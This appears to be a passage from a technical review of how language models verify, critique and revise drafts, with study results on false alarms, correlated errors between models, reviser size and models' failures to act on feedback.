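**Easy problems and false alarms.** Verifiers accepted more right answers as problems got easier, so the false alarm rate a fell. The detection rate d showed no clear trend. This seems to be because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one hard example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The bags match at the end if Bob picks either of the two balls that share a colour, so the chance is 2/6, or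 1/3. A small Qwen model got this right. GPT-4o, acting as verifier, rejected the answer because it decided that Bob had to return one specific ball and put the chance at 1/5 (its own reasoning would give 1/6).

On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false alarms contained a mistake of this kind, according to another model that read its reasoning, so most had some other cause. It was also debatable whether some were false alarms at all. In one benchmark question, the only information given is that platypuses are toothless mammals, and the expected answer to whether they are reptiles is "Uncertain". A verifier that rejected this in favour of "No" was using ordinary knowledge that the question didn't supply.

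A simple model of solving and comparing helps to explain these results. Suppose the verifier solves a problem correctly with probability s and accepts only answers that match its own. When it and the generator are both wrong, their answers match with probability q. Then

a = 1 − s and d = 1 − (1 − s)q.

Hard problems lower s and so raise the false alarm rate. If the answer can be any number, wrong answers rarely match, so q is small and d stays high even when the verifier can't solve the problem. If there are only three options and the verifier always picks one of the two wrong ones at random, it rejects every right answer and accepts half the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, is 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50% on the hardest reasoning problems, some of which had three options.

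**Weak generators' errors.** The generator's strength had a much larger effect on d. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier on mathematics, d was 68% for wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 17% for wrong answers from Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared generators only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so the difference can't come from stronger generators failing on harder problems. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of it, though, because an answer marked wrong is more likely to be right if it came from a strong model.

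The solve-and-compare model can't easily explain a detection rate of 17%. The verifier would have to fail on at least 83% of the problems and nearly always reach the same wrong answer as the generator. It more likely often follows the draft's argument without solving the problem independently.

Two examples support this explanation. In both, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added the odd-sum case to the even ones and got a probability of 1. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, caught the contradiction and worked out the right answer, 26/36. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 and got 25/36, and its later steps were all consistent with that omission. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, although it had solved the problem correctly when checking Llama's.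 Zhou and colleagues found that contradictions, arithmetic slips and missing answers became rarer as generators got stronger, which left verifiers with fewer obvious signs of error.

Verifiers also accepted more right answers from strong generators. The researchers call this increase mild, but a small rise in TPR can mean a large proportional fall in a. If TPR rose from 80% to 95%, for example, a would fall from 20% to 5%. That would match the fourfold fall in d and leave the ratio d/a unchanged, but a reviser who worked only on flagged drafts could still correct at most 17% of the errors.

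Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at verifying, but how much better depended on difficulty.

- On medium problems, with solve rates of 40% to 50%, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own solving ability, and the correlation was above 0.9.
- On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at around 65% to 70%. In one group, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they verified almost equally well. On hard knowledge and reasoning problems, better solvers gained little or nothing.
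- On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points. Noticing a subtle mistake in someone else's solution evidently takes more than being able to solve the problem.

The main trends for problem difficulty and generator strength held for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and for two other prompts, including one that told the verifier to solve the problem first. Two models trained for longer reasoning differed only in that they also detected more errors on easier problems. All of these models are well behind the current frontier, so the direction of the effects is more useful than the exact rates.

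### Filtering answers instead of revising them

A verifier can also improve results without a reviser. The generator writes many answers, the verifier rejects some, and the user takes one of those that remain. If the generator's baseline accuracy is p₀, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p₀(1 − a) / [p₀(1 − a) + (1 − p₀)(1 − d)].

Lu and colleagues call the difference between this share and p₀ the "verifier gain". It is positive whenever d is greater than a. Filtering with the reviewer from the earlier worked example (d = 70%, a = 20%) would raise the weaker generator's accuracy from 60% to 80% and the stronger generator's from 95% to about 98%. In the revision loop, the same reviewer lowered the stronger generator's accuracy to 91%. A false alarm does less harm in filtering because it discards a right answer instead of sending it for revision, which may make it wrong. The formula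 assumes that there are enough right answers to choose from, which may not hold on hard problems.

Weak generators' errors are easier to catch, so filtering can close much of the gap between a weak generator and a strong one. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter answers from Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B on 181 mathematics problems with solve rates of 70% to 80%. Filtering reduced the gap between the two models from 10.3 points to 2.5, or by 75.7%. This was a favourable case, since filtering mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap over the complete benchmarks.

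The approach can also save money. On the same 181 problems, GPT-4o alone got 95.2% right, and Qwen3-4B with GPT-4o as its verifier got 95.4%. The pair used 193 GPT-4o tokens per problem instead of 482, plus 551 tokens from the much cheaper small model. But Qwen3-4B scored 93.8% without a verifier, so verification added only 1.6 points.

In some cases a strong verifier adds almost nothing over a weak one. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers and found that the gap between the gains they produced narrowed on very easy problems, on very hard problems, and with strong generators. On easy problems both verifiers recognise right answers and there are few errors to remove, while on the hardest problems neither verifies well. With strong generators, both miss most of the errors. On reasoning problems from the strongest generator tested, the small verifier rejected a larger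 share of wrong answers than GPT-4o did. In these cases, replacing GPT-4o with the small model would lower accuracy only slightly, but neither verifier improved results by more than about 10 points.

### Noticing, locating and explaining an error

A verifier only has to notice an error, while a critic must also locate and explain it.

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed a way to compare these abilities in 2022. They trained models both to do a task, mainly summarising one aspect of a text, and to criticise the results. They then scored each model in three ways:

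- **Generator (G):** the average quality of one answer.
- **Discriminator (D):** the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's own estimate of whether each contains a flaw.
- **Critique (C):** the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the severity of the model's written criticisms. A person, or a program on the artificial tasks, judges whether each criticism is valid.

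If D is higher than C, the model can detect a poor answer more reliably than it can point to a valid flaw. D was higher for summaries and 3-SAT, but C was higher for addition and reading comprehension questions. Larger models did not consistently close the gap. A positive gap is also hard to interpret because, as Saunders and colleagues point out, a model might recognise a careless writer's style and mark the summary down without having found a mistake.

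People also found it easier to recognise a flaw than to find one. The researchers asked writers to hide a flaw in their summaries. Other workers found it 27% of the time when they worked alone and 45% of the time when they could see eight criticisms written by a model. The summaries' writers considered a similar share of the workers' comments valid in both cases, 73% and 71%, so the workers weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested.

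Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested separately whether models can locate errors. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 and labelled the first mistake in each. In one, the model had to sort four words alphabetically. It left out "hypochlorite" in the fourth step but included it in the final answer, which was correct. A verifier that checks only the answer should accept this solution, even though a critic should object to the reasoning.

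GPT-4 had the best overall score, but it correctly named the first wrong step, or said there was none, in only 52.9% of cases. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on the four tasks they labelled. Asking models to check each step separately made them worse at recognising solutions with no mistakes, probably because each check is another chance for a false alarm. If a reviewer wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and these false alarms are independent, it will flag about 40% of error-free ten-step solutions.

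The researchers then told PaLM 2 where the first mistake was and had it start again from that point. For comparison, they had it restart from a random step.

| Task | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
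| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Knowing where the mistake was roughly doubled the correction rate on most tasks. Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck, but more than half the wrong answers on every task stayed wrong even when the model was given the exact location. Revision also made some correct answers wrong. On the shuffled objects task, the correction and damage rates in the table imply that gains and losses cancel at a baseline accuracy of about 87%, so a generator above that level would lose accuracy even if it were told exactly where its mistakes were.

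A draft's layout affects how easily a model can locate an error. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had eight models write solutions in distinct steps. When told an answer was wrong, the model named the first faulty step, and the system restarted from just before it. The models corrected 34% more wrong solutions this way than when the same text appeared as one continuous passage and they had to quote the faulty part. Larger models also located errors more precisely.

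*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models good at solving mathematics problems still struggled to find the error in a student's work, even when given the correct solution. They did better when given a corrected version of the student's own solution, probably because it follows the student's steps more closely and so makes it easier to see where the student went wrong.

Models can also find the right sentence but misjudge whether it is wrong. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. On one dataset, when models flagged a note that did contain an error, the evidence they cited overlapped with the faulty sentence 69% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Yet they often flagged both notes in a pair. In 38% of those failures, the model had cited the relevant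 sentence in both notes, even though it was correct in one of them.

In chemistry, different models led on different parts of the job. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MolErr2Fix*, asked models to find errors in descriptions of molecules. Among the general-purpose and reasoning models tested without worked examples, a different one came first on each measure:

| Model | Error types detected | Errors located | Errors explained | Errors corrected |
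|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 76.8% | 41.1% | 21.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 35.0% | 50.2% | 15.2% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 44.8% | 24.1% | 43.1% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.2% | 27.9% | 10.0% | 12.5% |

For the explanation and correction tasks, the researchers told the model which passage was wrong, so the low scores on those tasks don't come from failures to locate the error. One specialist chemistry model detected every error type, but it did so by flagging nearly everything, and only 4.2% of its flags were right.

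### When reviewer and generator make the same mistakes

A reviewer that shares the generator's misconceptions will approve the errors they cause. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

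In the solve-and-compare model, this matching rate is q. A verifier that solves half the problems would detect 83% of errors if q were 33%, but only 70% if q were 60%. Kim and colleagues used models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. The graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

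More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On the first set, a pair's matching rate was about two points higher when both models came from the same company, and it rose by more than five points with a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy. A stronger reviewer therefore makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them match a strong generator's mistakes.

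Adding more reviewers helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of φ = 0.391 between the errors of nine model judges. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges as

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

which for k = 9 is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, when independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

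Lu and colleagues found evidence that choosing a reviewer from a different model family helps. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of other models in the same family, and most from checking those of other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions resembled their own. However, part of the advantage of checking across families may come from differences in strength. The strongest families in the study, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, were mostly checking weaker generators when they reviewed other families' work, and weaker generators make errors that are easier to catch.

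Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found much less benefit. They had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, this share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

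The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than variety. Suppose one model is the generator, the other is its reviewer, and each accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the reviewer rejects 51% of the false claims that the generator accepted. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 raises this to 59%, while halving the reviewer's error rate instead raises it to 68%. If the generator's error rate falls to 5% and the correlation is 0.26, a reviewer with a 20% error rate rejects only 35% of the false claims that the generator accepted. A strong generator's errors can thus be harder to catch than a weak one's, even when they are no more correlated with the reviewer's.

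The two studies may disagree because they measure different things. The verifiers in Lu and colleagues' tests read another model's written solution, so a familiar style of reasoning could persuade them. Those in Gorbett and colleagues' tests judged short fixed claims, without an argument from another model. Lu and colleagues' task is closer to draft review, but their results don't justify choosing a much weaker reviewer for the sake of variety.

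Shared errors are hard to measure without an answer key, because agreement looks the same whether both models are right or both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues partly solved this problem by asking models about opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. For example, if two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one, the check detects 6 shared errors and misses the other 4. It works least well for models that rarely contradict themselves, because two such models can both accept the false claim and reject the true one.

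## How well the reviser uses criticism

Once a reviewer flags a draft, the outcome depends on the reviser's repair rate r and breakage rate b. The reviewer's comments affect both rates, so you can't tell from a loop's final score whether a poor result came from bad advice or from a reviser that couldn't use good advice. Two sets of experiments from August 2026 separate these causes by changing the model in one role and keeping the rest of the loop the same.

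### Changing the size of one role at a time

Yang and colleagues, who supplied the San Francisco schedule, tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion. They tried every size in one role and used the largest model in the family for the other two. Each draft went through one round of critique and revision.

The five tasks were planning meetings (scored by the share of schedules that break no constraint), summarising news articles (the share of reference points covered), solving logic puzzles (the share of correct cells), speeding up computer programs (the share that still work and run faster) and supplying a missing sentence in a short story (GPT-4's rating of how well it fits). The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest scores as one role's model changes, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

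| Task | Family | Generator varied | Critic varied | Reviser varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting planning | Qwen3 | 16.0 (6.2) | 9.0 (3.1) | 32.0 (11.2) |
| | Gemma 3 | 24.0 (8.8) | 8.0 (2.9) | 34.0 (12.6) |
| News summaries | Qwen3 | 10.0 (4.0) | 8.0 (3.1) | 23.4 (9.0) |
| | Gemma 3 | 25.1 (9.6) | 6.3 (2.2) | 16.8 (6.4) |
| Logic puzzles | Qwen3 | 8.7 (3.1) | 3.9 (1.5) | 13.4 (4.7) |
| | Gemma 3 | 27.6 (10.7) | 5.8 (2.3) | 17.5 (6.7) |
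| Code optimisation | Qwen3 | 28.0 (10.4) | 4.0 (1.6) | 50.0 (20.6) |
| | Gemma 3 | 37.5 (14.8) | 5.0 (1.9) | 17.0 (6.5) |
| Story sentence | Qwen3 | 2.8 (1.0) | 0.6 (0.2) | 5.6 (2.0) |
| | Gemma 3 | 2.5 (1.0) | 0.6 (0.3) | 4.4 (1.9) |

The critic's size mattered least in every row. With Qwen3, the reviser's size mattered most on all five tasks. On code optimisation, it moved the score by 50 points, while the critic's size moved it by 4. With Gemma 3, however, the generator's size mattered more than the reviser's on summaries, logic puzzles and code. The results therefore support saving money on the critic more strongly than they support favouring the reviser over the generator.

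The reviser's size was always likely to matter, because only the reviser's text is scored. A reviser that drops a line of code loses the points no matter how good the draft was, and a strong reviser can ignore a poor draft and solve the task again.

Even a tiny critic was much better than none. Yang and colleagues compared revision using the 0.6-billion-parameter critic's comments with revision without any comments. The critic added about 10 points on meeting planning, 5 on summaries, 8 on logic puzzles, 9 to 11 on code optimisation and 4 on the story rating. On code, adding any critic improved the score at least twice as much as replacing the worst critic with the best.

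One reason is that the small critic's comments were not much worse than the large one's. Yang and colleagues graded samples of 50 critiques from each and found that, on logic puzzles, 64% of the small critic's comments and 70% of the large critic's contained no misleading advice. The large critic's main advantage was finding more of the errors. They also suspect that the reviser didn't use some of this extra information, since the more complete critiques improved the results only modestly.

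### What a weak reviser does to a strong draft

With Qwen3-32B as both generator and critic, revision lowered the score in 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size. The smallest reviser lowered it on all five tasks, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter revisers never did. Revision also lowered the score in 9 of 30 combinations with Qwen3-14B as generator and critic, 8 of 30 with Qwen3-8B and 8 of 20 with Gemma 3.

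The break-even condition helps to explain these losses. The reviser rewrote every draft, so the correction rate c equalled r and the damage rate γ equalled b. A strong generator gave it many correct drafts that it could make wrong. Yang and colleagues published only total scores, so we can't calculate r and b for their revisers.

Fifty failures were read by hand. In each, the 0.6-billion-parameter reviser made the draft worse, while the 32-billion-parameter reviser did better with the same draft and critique. In 41 of the 50, the critique was not misleading, but the small reviser changed parts of the draft that were already correct. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the large reviser ignored.

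These cases show that a good critique doesn't protect a draft from a weak reviser. The finding that 82% of the damage followed sound advice can't be generalized to all damage, because the researchers picked cases in which a better reviser had succeeded. Most critiques were also not misleading, so most failures would follow sound advice even if the critique made no difference.

A reviser may have to make changes that aren't in the critique, as in a small logic puzzle from the study's prompts. Eric lives in the first of two houses and Arnold in the second. The draft gives Eric a Samsung phone and a colonial house, and Arnold an iPhone and a Victorian house. One clue is that the Samsung owner lives in the Victorian house, so the first house must be Victorian, according to the critique. A reviser who changes only that entry leaves two Victorian houses, although each style can appear only once.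 The reviser must also make Arnold's house colonial and leave the names and phones unchanged.

The experiment has several limits that bear on how far its results apply:

- It covers one round. A better critic might matter more over several rounds, once the obvious errors have gone.
- Yang and colleagues chose easier problems for two tasks, with at most five people to meet or ten cells to fill in. Harder problems may contain errors that only a large critic can find.
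- They capped every output at 700 tokens, which leaves little room for step-by-step reasoning and could cut off a long plan or program.
- The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for frontier models.
- They did not compare the loop with fresh attempts at equal compute.

Flawed samples in the published prompts are another reason for doubt. The sample solution in the generator's meeting prompt is the evening schedule described earlier, which breaks two constraints. The sample solution in its logic prompt is the faulty draft about Eric and Arnold. In the code prompt, the sample critique objects to a slow line that the draft has already replaced. If the models were given these as worked examples, the generators may have written worse drafts than they were capable of, leaving more for revision to fix.

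### The same critique, different revisers

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, using 1,000 writing tasks from the WritingBench benchmark. In one set of tests, a smaller and a larger critic commented on the same draft, and the same model revised it with each critique. In the other, a smaller and a larger reviser worked from the same draft and critique.

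The study used three measures, each on a ten-point scale. A judge model rated the quality of each critique without seeing the revision, then rated adherence, or how fully the revision carried out the critique. The benchmark's evaluator scored the draft and the revision, and the gain is the difference between those scores. The table shows how each measure changed when a larger model took over the role.

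| Draft written by | Larger model in one role | Critique quality | Adherence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Critic, 8B → 32B | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | Critic, 8B → 32B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | Critic, 8B → 32B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Critic, 8B → 70B | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Critic, 8B → 70B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reviser, 4B → 32B | same critique | +1.30 | +0.38 |
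| Qwen3-8B | Reviser, 8B → 32B | same critique | +1.00 | +0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Reviser, 3B → 70B | same critique | +1.76 | +0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reviser, 8B → 70B | same critique | +1.09 | +0.32 |

On average, a larger reviser added about 0.39 points and a larger critic about 0.09. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues conclude that a critique's usefulness depends on the model that revises. But the larger critics' comments were only slightly better, by at most a third of a point out of ten, so we should expect only a small gain. The results show that making a critic larger is a poor way to improve its comments, but leave open whether much better comments would help.

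One task was a martial-arts story in which calligraphy shapes the characters and themes. The 8-billion-parameter critic recommended a former rival, a link between calligraphy and freedom, and an ending that shows the journey's effect on society. Qwen3-8B added the rival, expanded the mentor's part and had villagers adopt the hero's calligraphy as a symbol of peace. The 32-billion-parameter critic recommended a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the antagonist's motives, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. Qwen3-8B added a few symbols and one subtler exchange, but never connected the rival to the climax and kept the preachy dialogue. The judge rated the second critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but adherence was lower (3.50 against 8.75).

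In another case, the larger critic asked for a love poem of 12 to 14 lines with varied line lengths and a seasonal arc. The revision used several of the suggested images but had 17 lines, which exceeded the limits in both the critique and the original request. In a third case, a critic asked for named recent studies in a report on quantum computing. The reviser had no sources to consult and added citations with little to support them. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues chose these cases because they fit the pattern, and they warn against concluding that small critics are generally better.

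A reviser can make more useful changes and still get a lower adherence score, because an ambitious critique is harder to carry out in full. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as revisers, adherence fell as the critic got larger, but the writing improved slightly.

The comparison of revisers doesn't account for the possibility that a larger model might write a better second version without any critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues tested how much the content of a critique matters for one reviser, Qwen3-8B. On a 100-point scale, a second pass with no critique added 0.97 points, and a generic request for improvement added 1.01. Comments from a critic trained to help this particular reviser added 2.78, but comments the same critic had written about other drafts added only 0.55, less than no critique at all. Rewriting alone thus accounted for about a third of the gain from the trained critic's relevant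 comments.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compare a large and a small reviser in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted errors in 500 good answers, for example by deleting part of a database command so that it would erase every user instead of only the inactive ones. They also collected 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained about an answer. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B revised the answers with and without the feedback, and a stronger model judged whether each revision resolved the issue. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

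| Errors | Reviser | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Gain as a share of the issues left without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 61% |
| From real users | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| From real users | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 36% |

The small reviser gained more points from feedback because it had more left to fix. But feedback helped the large reviser fix a slightly larger share of the remaining planted errors and a much larger share of the remaining real complaints. A larger reviser therefore raises r both by finding more problems on its own and by making better use of feedback. The figures for real users are rough because human annotators agreed only weakly with the judge on real complaints, though they agreed well on planted errors.

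Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that model judges can miss successful repairs. They took planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only when given feedback, and asked a judge to choose between the revisions made with and without it. The judge picked the corrected revision 55% of the time for these planted errors and 34% for real complaints. WritingBench also relies on a model evaluator, so its scores may understate how much critique helps a reviser.

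### Near-ideal feedback

A reviser might fail because even a large critic gives it poor advice. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving the critic the answers. Five models each served as both generator and reviser: three Llama models, each with at least 70 billion total parameters, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Whenever an answer was wrong, the critic, GPT-4.1 mini, received the correct answer, a worked solution if the dataset had one, and all the earlier attempts and comments. It had to explain what had gone wrong without revealing the answer, and a program masked the answer if it appeared anyway. The reviser then tried again, up to ten times.

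In one example, Michael starts with 58 golf balls, loses 23 on Tuesday and 2 more on Wednesday. The model correctly calculates that 35 remain after Tuesday, but then subtracts 2 from 58 and answers 56. The feedback is to subtract 2 from 35, and the model then answers 33.

Only wrong answers went back for revision, so the loop had a perfect verifier and could not turn right answers into wrong ones. Its results therefore measure only r, the share of wrong answers corrected in each round. If r stayed at even 20%, ten rounds would correct 89% of the errors. Instead, accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then much more slowly. Jiang and colleagues compared accuracy with the score a model would reach if it acted on all the feedback, allowing for faulty feedback. After ten rounds, the best models were still 15 to 25 points below that score on AIME 2024 and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA,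 a set of difficult science questions. On base-16 multiplication, no model got more than 20% right.

Good explanations still helped a great deal. With GPT-4.1 mini's comments, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73% of the AIME problems, 27 points more than when it learned only that its answers were wrong. On GPQA the difference was 11 points. These gains are compatible with the small effect of critic size in the other experiments, because the critic here knew the answer, and knowing the answer improves a critique far more than making the critic larger does.

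Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the causes of the errors that remained after the last round, and human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its decisions. Claude 3.7 with extended thinking had failed to incorporate sound feedback in 63% of its remaining errors on MMLU Pro (a broad knowledge test), 72% on trivia questions, 86% on GPQA and 100% on AIME. Most of its other errors came from faulty feedback.

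The paper's category for this failure, "feedback resistance", also includes models that tried to follow the advice and couldn't, although the name suggests stubbornness. One problem asks for the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout answered 1/4 because it assumed that the region near the centre is a smaller rectangle. The feedback explained that the region's edges are slanted lines, each halfway between the centre and a corner. Each line cuts a quarter of the rectangle in half, so the answer is 1/2. When asked whether its understanding had changed, the model said yes and described the slanted lines correctly. It then drew the wrong region again and answered 1/4.

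When the researchers asked models whether they understood the feedback, the models said yes more than 95% of the time. A reviser's acknowledgement is therefore no evidence that it will fix the problem.

In another of the paper's examples of resistance, the model may well have been right. The question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout chose wheat and named Norman Borlaug, whose wheat breeding in Mexico is where histories of the period usually start. The answer key had a different crop, presumably rice. The feedback was vague, mentioning a "specific cereal", and the model chose wheat again.

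Doubtful answer keys can't explain all the failures, though. A model that has four options and never repeats a rejected one must find the expected answer by its fourth attempt. Many models instead kept returning to the same one or two choices, so they weren't even using the information that those choices had been rejected.

Lee and colleagues report a much better result on their checklist benchmark. With targeted feedback, proprietary models and open models with more than 70 billion parameters reached near-perfect answers within five turns. The difference is probably due to how much work the feedback leaves to the reviser. Telling a model which required points are missing nearly gives it the content, whereas a model given a masked hint on an olympiad-style problem still has to do the mathematics.

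### Why models repeat wrong answers

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for the errors that survived.

The researchers found no consistent link between how much Llama 3.3 improved and how well known the subject of each question was, as measured by Wikipedia page views. A link seemed possible because a model might hold on to what it learned about well-known people and places.

Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although six-digit problems need more steps. This is weak evidence about longer reasoning in general because it covers only one model and two similar tasks.

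At least one of the three Llama models ended with a wrong answer on 29 GPQA questions, but all three did so on only two of them. The overlap was larger on AIME, where all three were wrong on 5 of 14 such questions.

**Prompt layout.** Presenting the earlier attempts as a conversation instead of a single block of text made little difference.

The model's confidence did predict the result. To measure it, Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to a question and grouped those that agreed. If P(Cᵢ) is the probability of group i, the semantic entropy is

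H = −Σ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ).

The uncertainty measure is zero when all 50 answers agree and rises as they spread out. The researchers compared it with the improvement rate, (final accuracy − initial accuracy)/(1 − initial accuracy). Since no right answer could become wrong, the improvement rate equals the correction rate c over all ten rounds. It rose from near zero for the most confident answers to between 0.4 and 0.8 for the least confident.

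This link partly reflects how the researchers measured confidence, because they drew the 50 answers with the previous attempt and the feedback already in the prompt. If nearly all of the answers agree on a wrong one, the feedback has already failed, and another attempt will probably fail too. A different confidence measure, based on the probability of each token in the first answer, predicted whether that answer was right but not whether feedback would improve it.

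Adding more randomness in each round to vary the answers had little effect by itself, because the models mostly found new wrong answers. Accuracy improved more when the system also generated 25 answers and threw out any that had already failed, but it still fell short of the target.

Some models repeat an error because it appears in their prompt. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that write commands to other programs. After a command failed, the system added the command and its error message to the prompt, and every model became more likely to write the same command again. When the models always chose the most probable token, they reproduced the failed command word for word 19% of the time, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the old command in the prompt, and little came from the error message.

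A fresh attempt avoids this problem, which a reviser working from the old draft faces in every round. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) found that for code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, no kind of feedback made repair better than fresh attempts with the same amount of output. The test used only tasks the models had not previously solved, so it is weak evidence about easier repairs.

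### Giving up right answers

We can't estimate b from the friction experiments, because no right answer was sent back for revision. Other experiments show that models can also be too willing to change their answers. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model was told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model then changed 22% to 32% of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed only about 6% of its wrong answers.

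With those rates, r/b is between about 0.19 and 0.27. A model that starts at 50% accuracy then breaks even only if the reviewer flags wrong answers roughly four to five times as often as right ones. The reviewer in the earlier worked example, with a ratio of 3.5, would lower this model's accuracy.

Weaker models seem to abandon correct answers more often after criticism. In *MyMentorLLM* (2026), models played trainee therapists who diagnosed simulated patients and then received feedback from a mentor. The smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, abandoned 12% to 16% of its correct diagnoses. Qwen3.5-9B abandoned 4.8%, and the larger models almost none. Feedback raised accuracy in five of the seven conditions but lowered it in the two that used the smallest model.

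More detailed feedback doesn't reliably help. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) added a critic's explanations to warnings that an agent (a model carrying out a task in several steps) was about to fail. The explanations helped Qwen-3-8B slightly but made MiniMax-M2.1 much worse. An explanation can raise r, but it also gives the model more reasons to abandon an approach that was working.

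### Choosing a model to revise

Newer and stronger models also differ in how well they revise. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 frontier models on seven benchmarks, including coding, instruction following and medical questions. They compared pass@5 on independent attempts with Seq@5, which allows five attempts in a row with feedback after each failure.

On HumanEval Pro, a programming benchmark, the gap between the best and worst of four models was 11 points on pass@5, where they worked without feedback, and 52 points on Seq@5, where the feedback gave details of the failed tests. The models differed much more in how well they revised than in how well they worked alone. On an instruction-following benchmark, feedback instead shrank the gap from 33 points to 7.

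Some models resubmitted their work unchanged. Others fixed everything the feedback mentioned but broke a requirement that the previous version had met, as the smallest Qwen3 reviser did. Even so, revision could be well worth doing. On one set of specialist reasoning tasks, independent attempts solved at most about 14%, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% within five attempts with feedback. However, some of the critics in the study could see the grading criteria, which helped the models repair far more of the failed requirements, so a critic without that information would probably help less.

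A short trial can identify a good reviser. Yen and colleagues simulated a user who tries the four models on ten programming tasks and keeps the best model. On HumanEval Pro, models chosen by pass@5 solved an average of 71% of new tasks when given feedback. Models chosen after a trial of three attempts with feedback solved 97%, and the trial cost about a fifth less.

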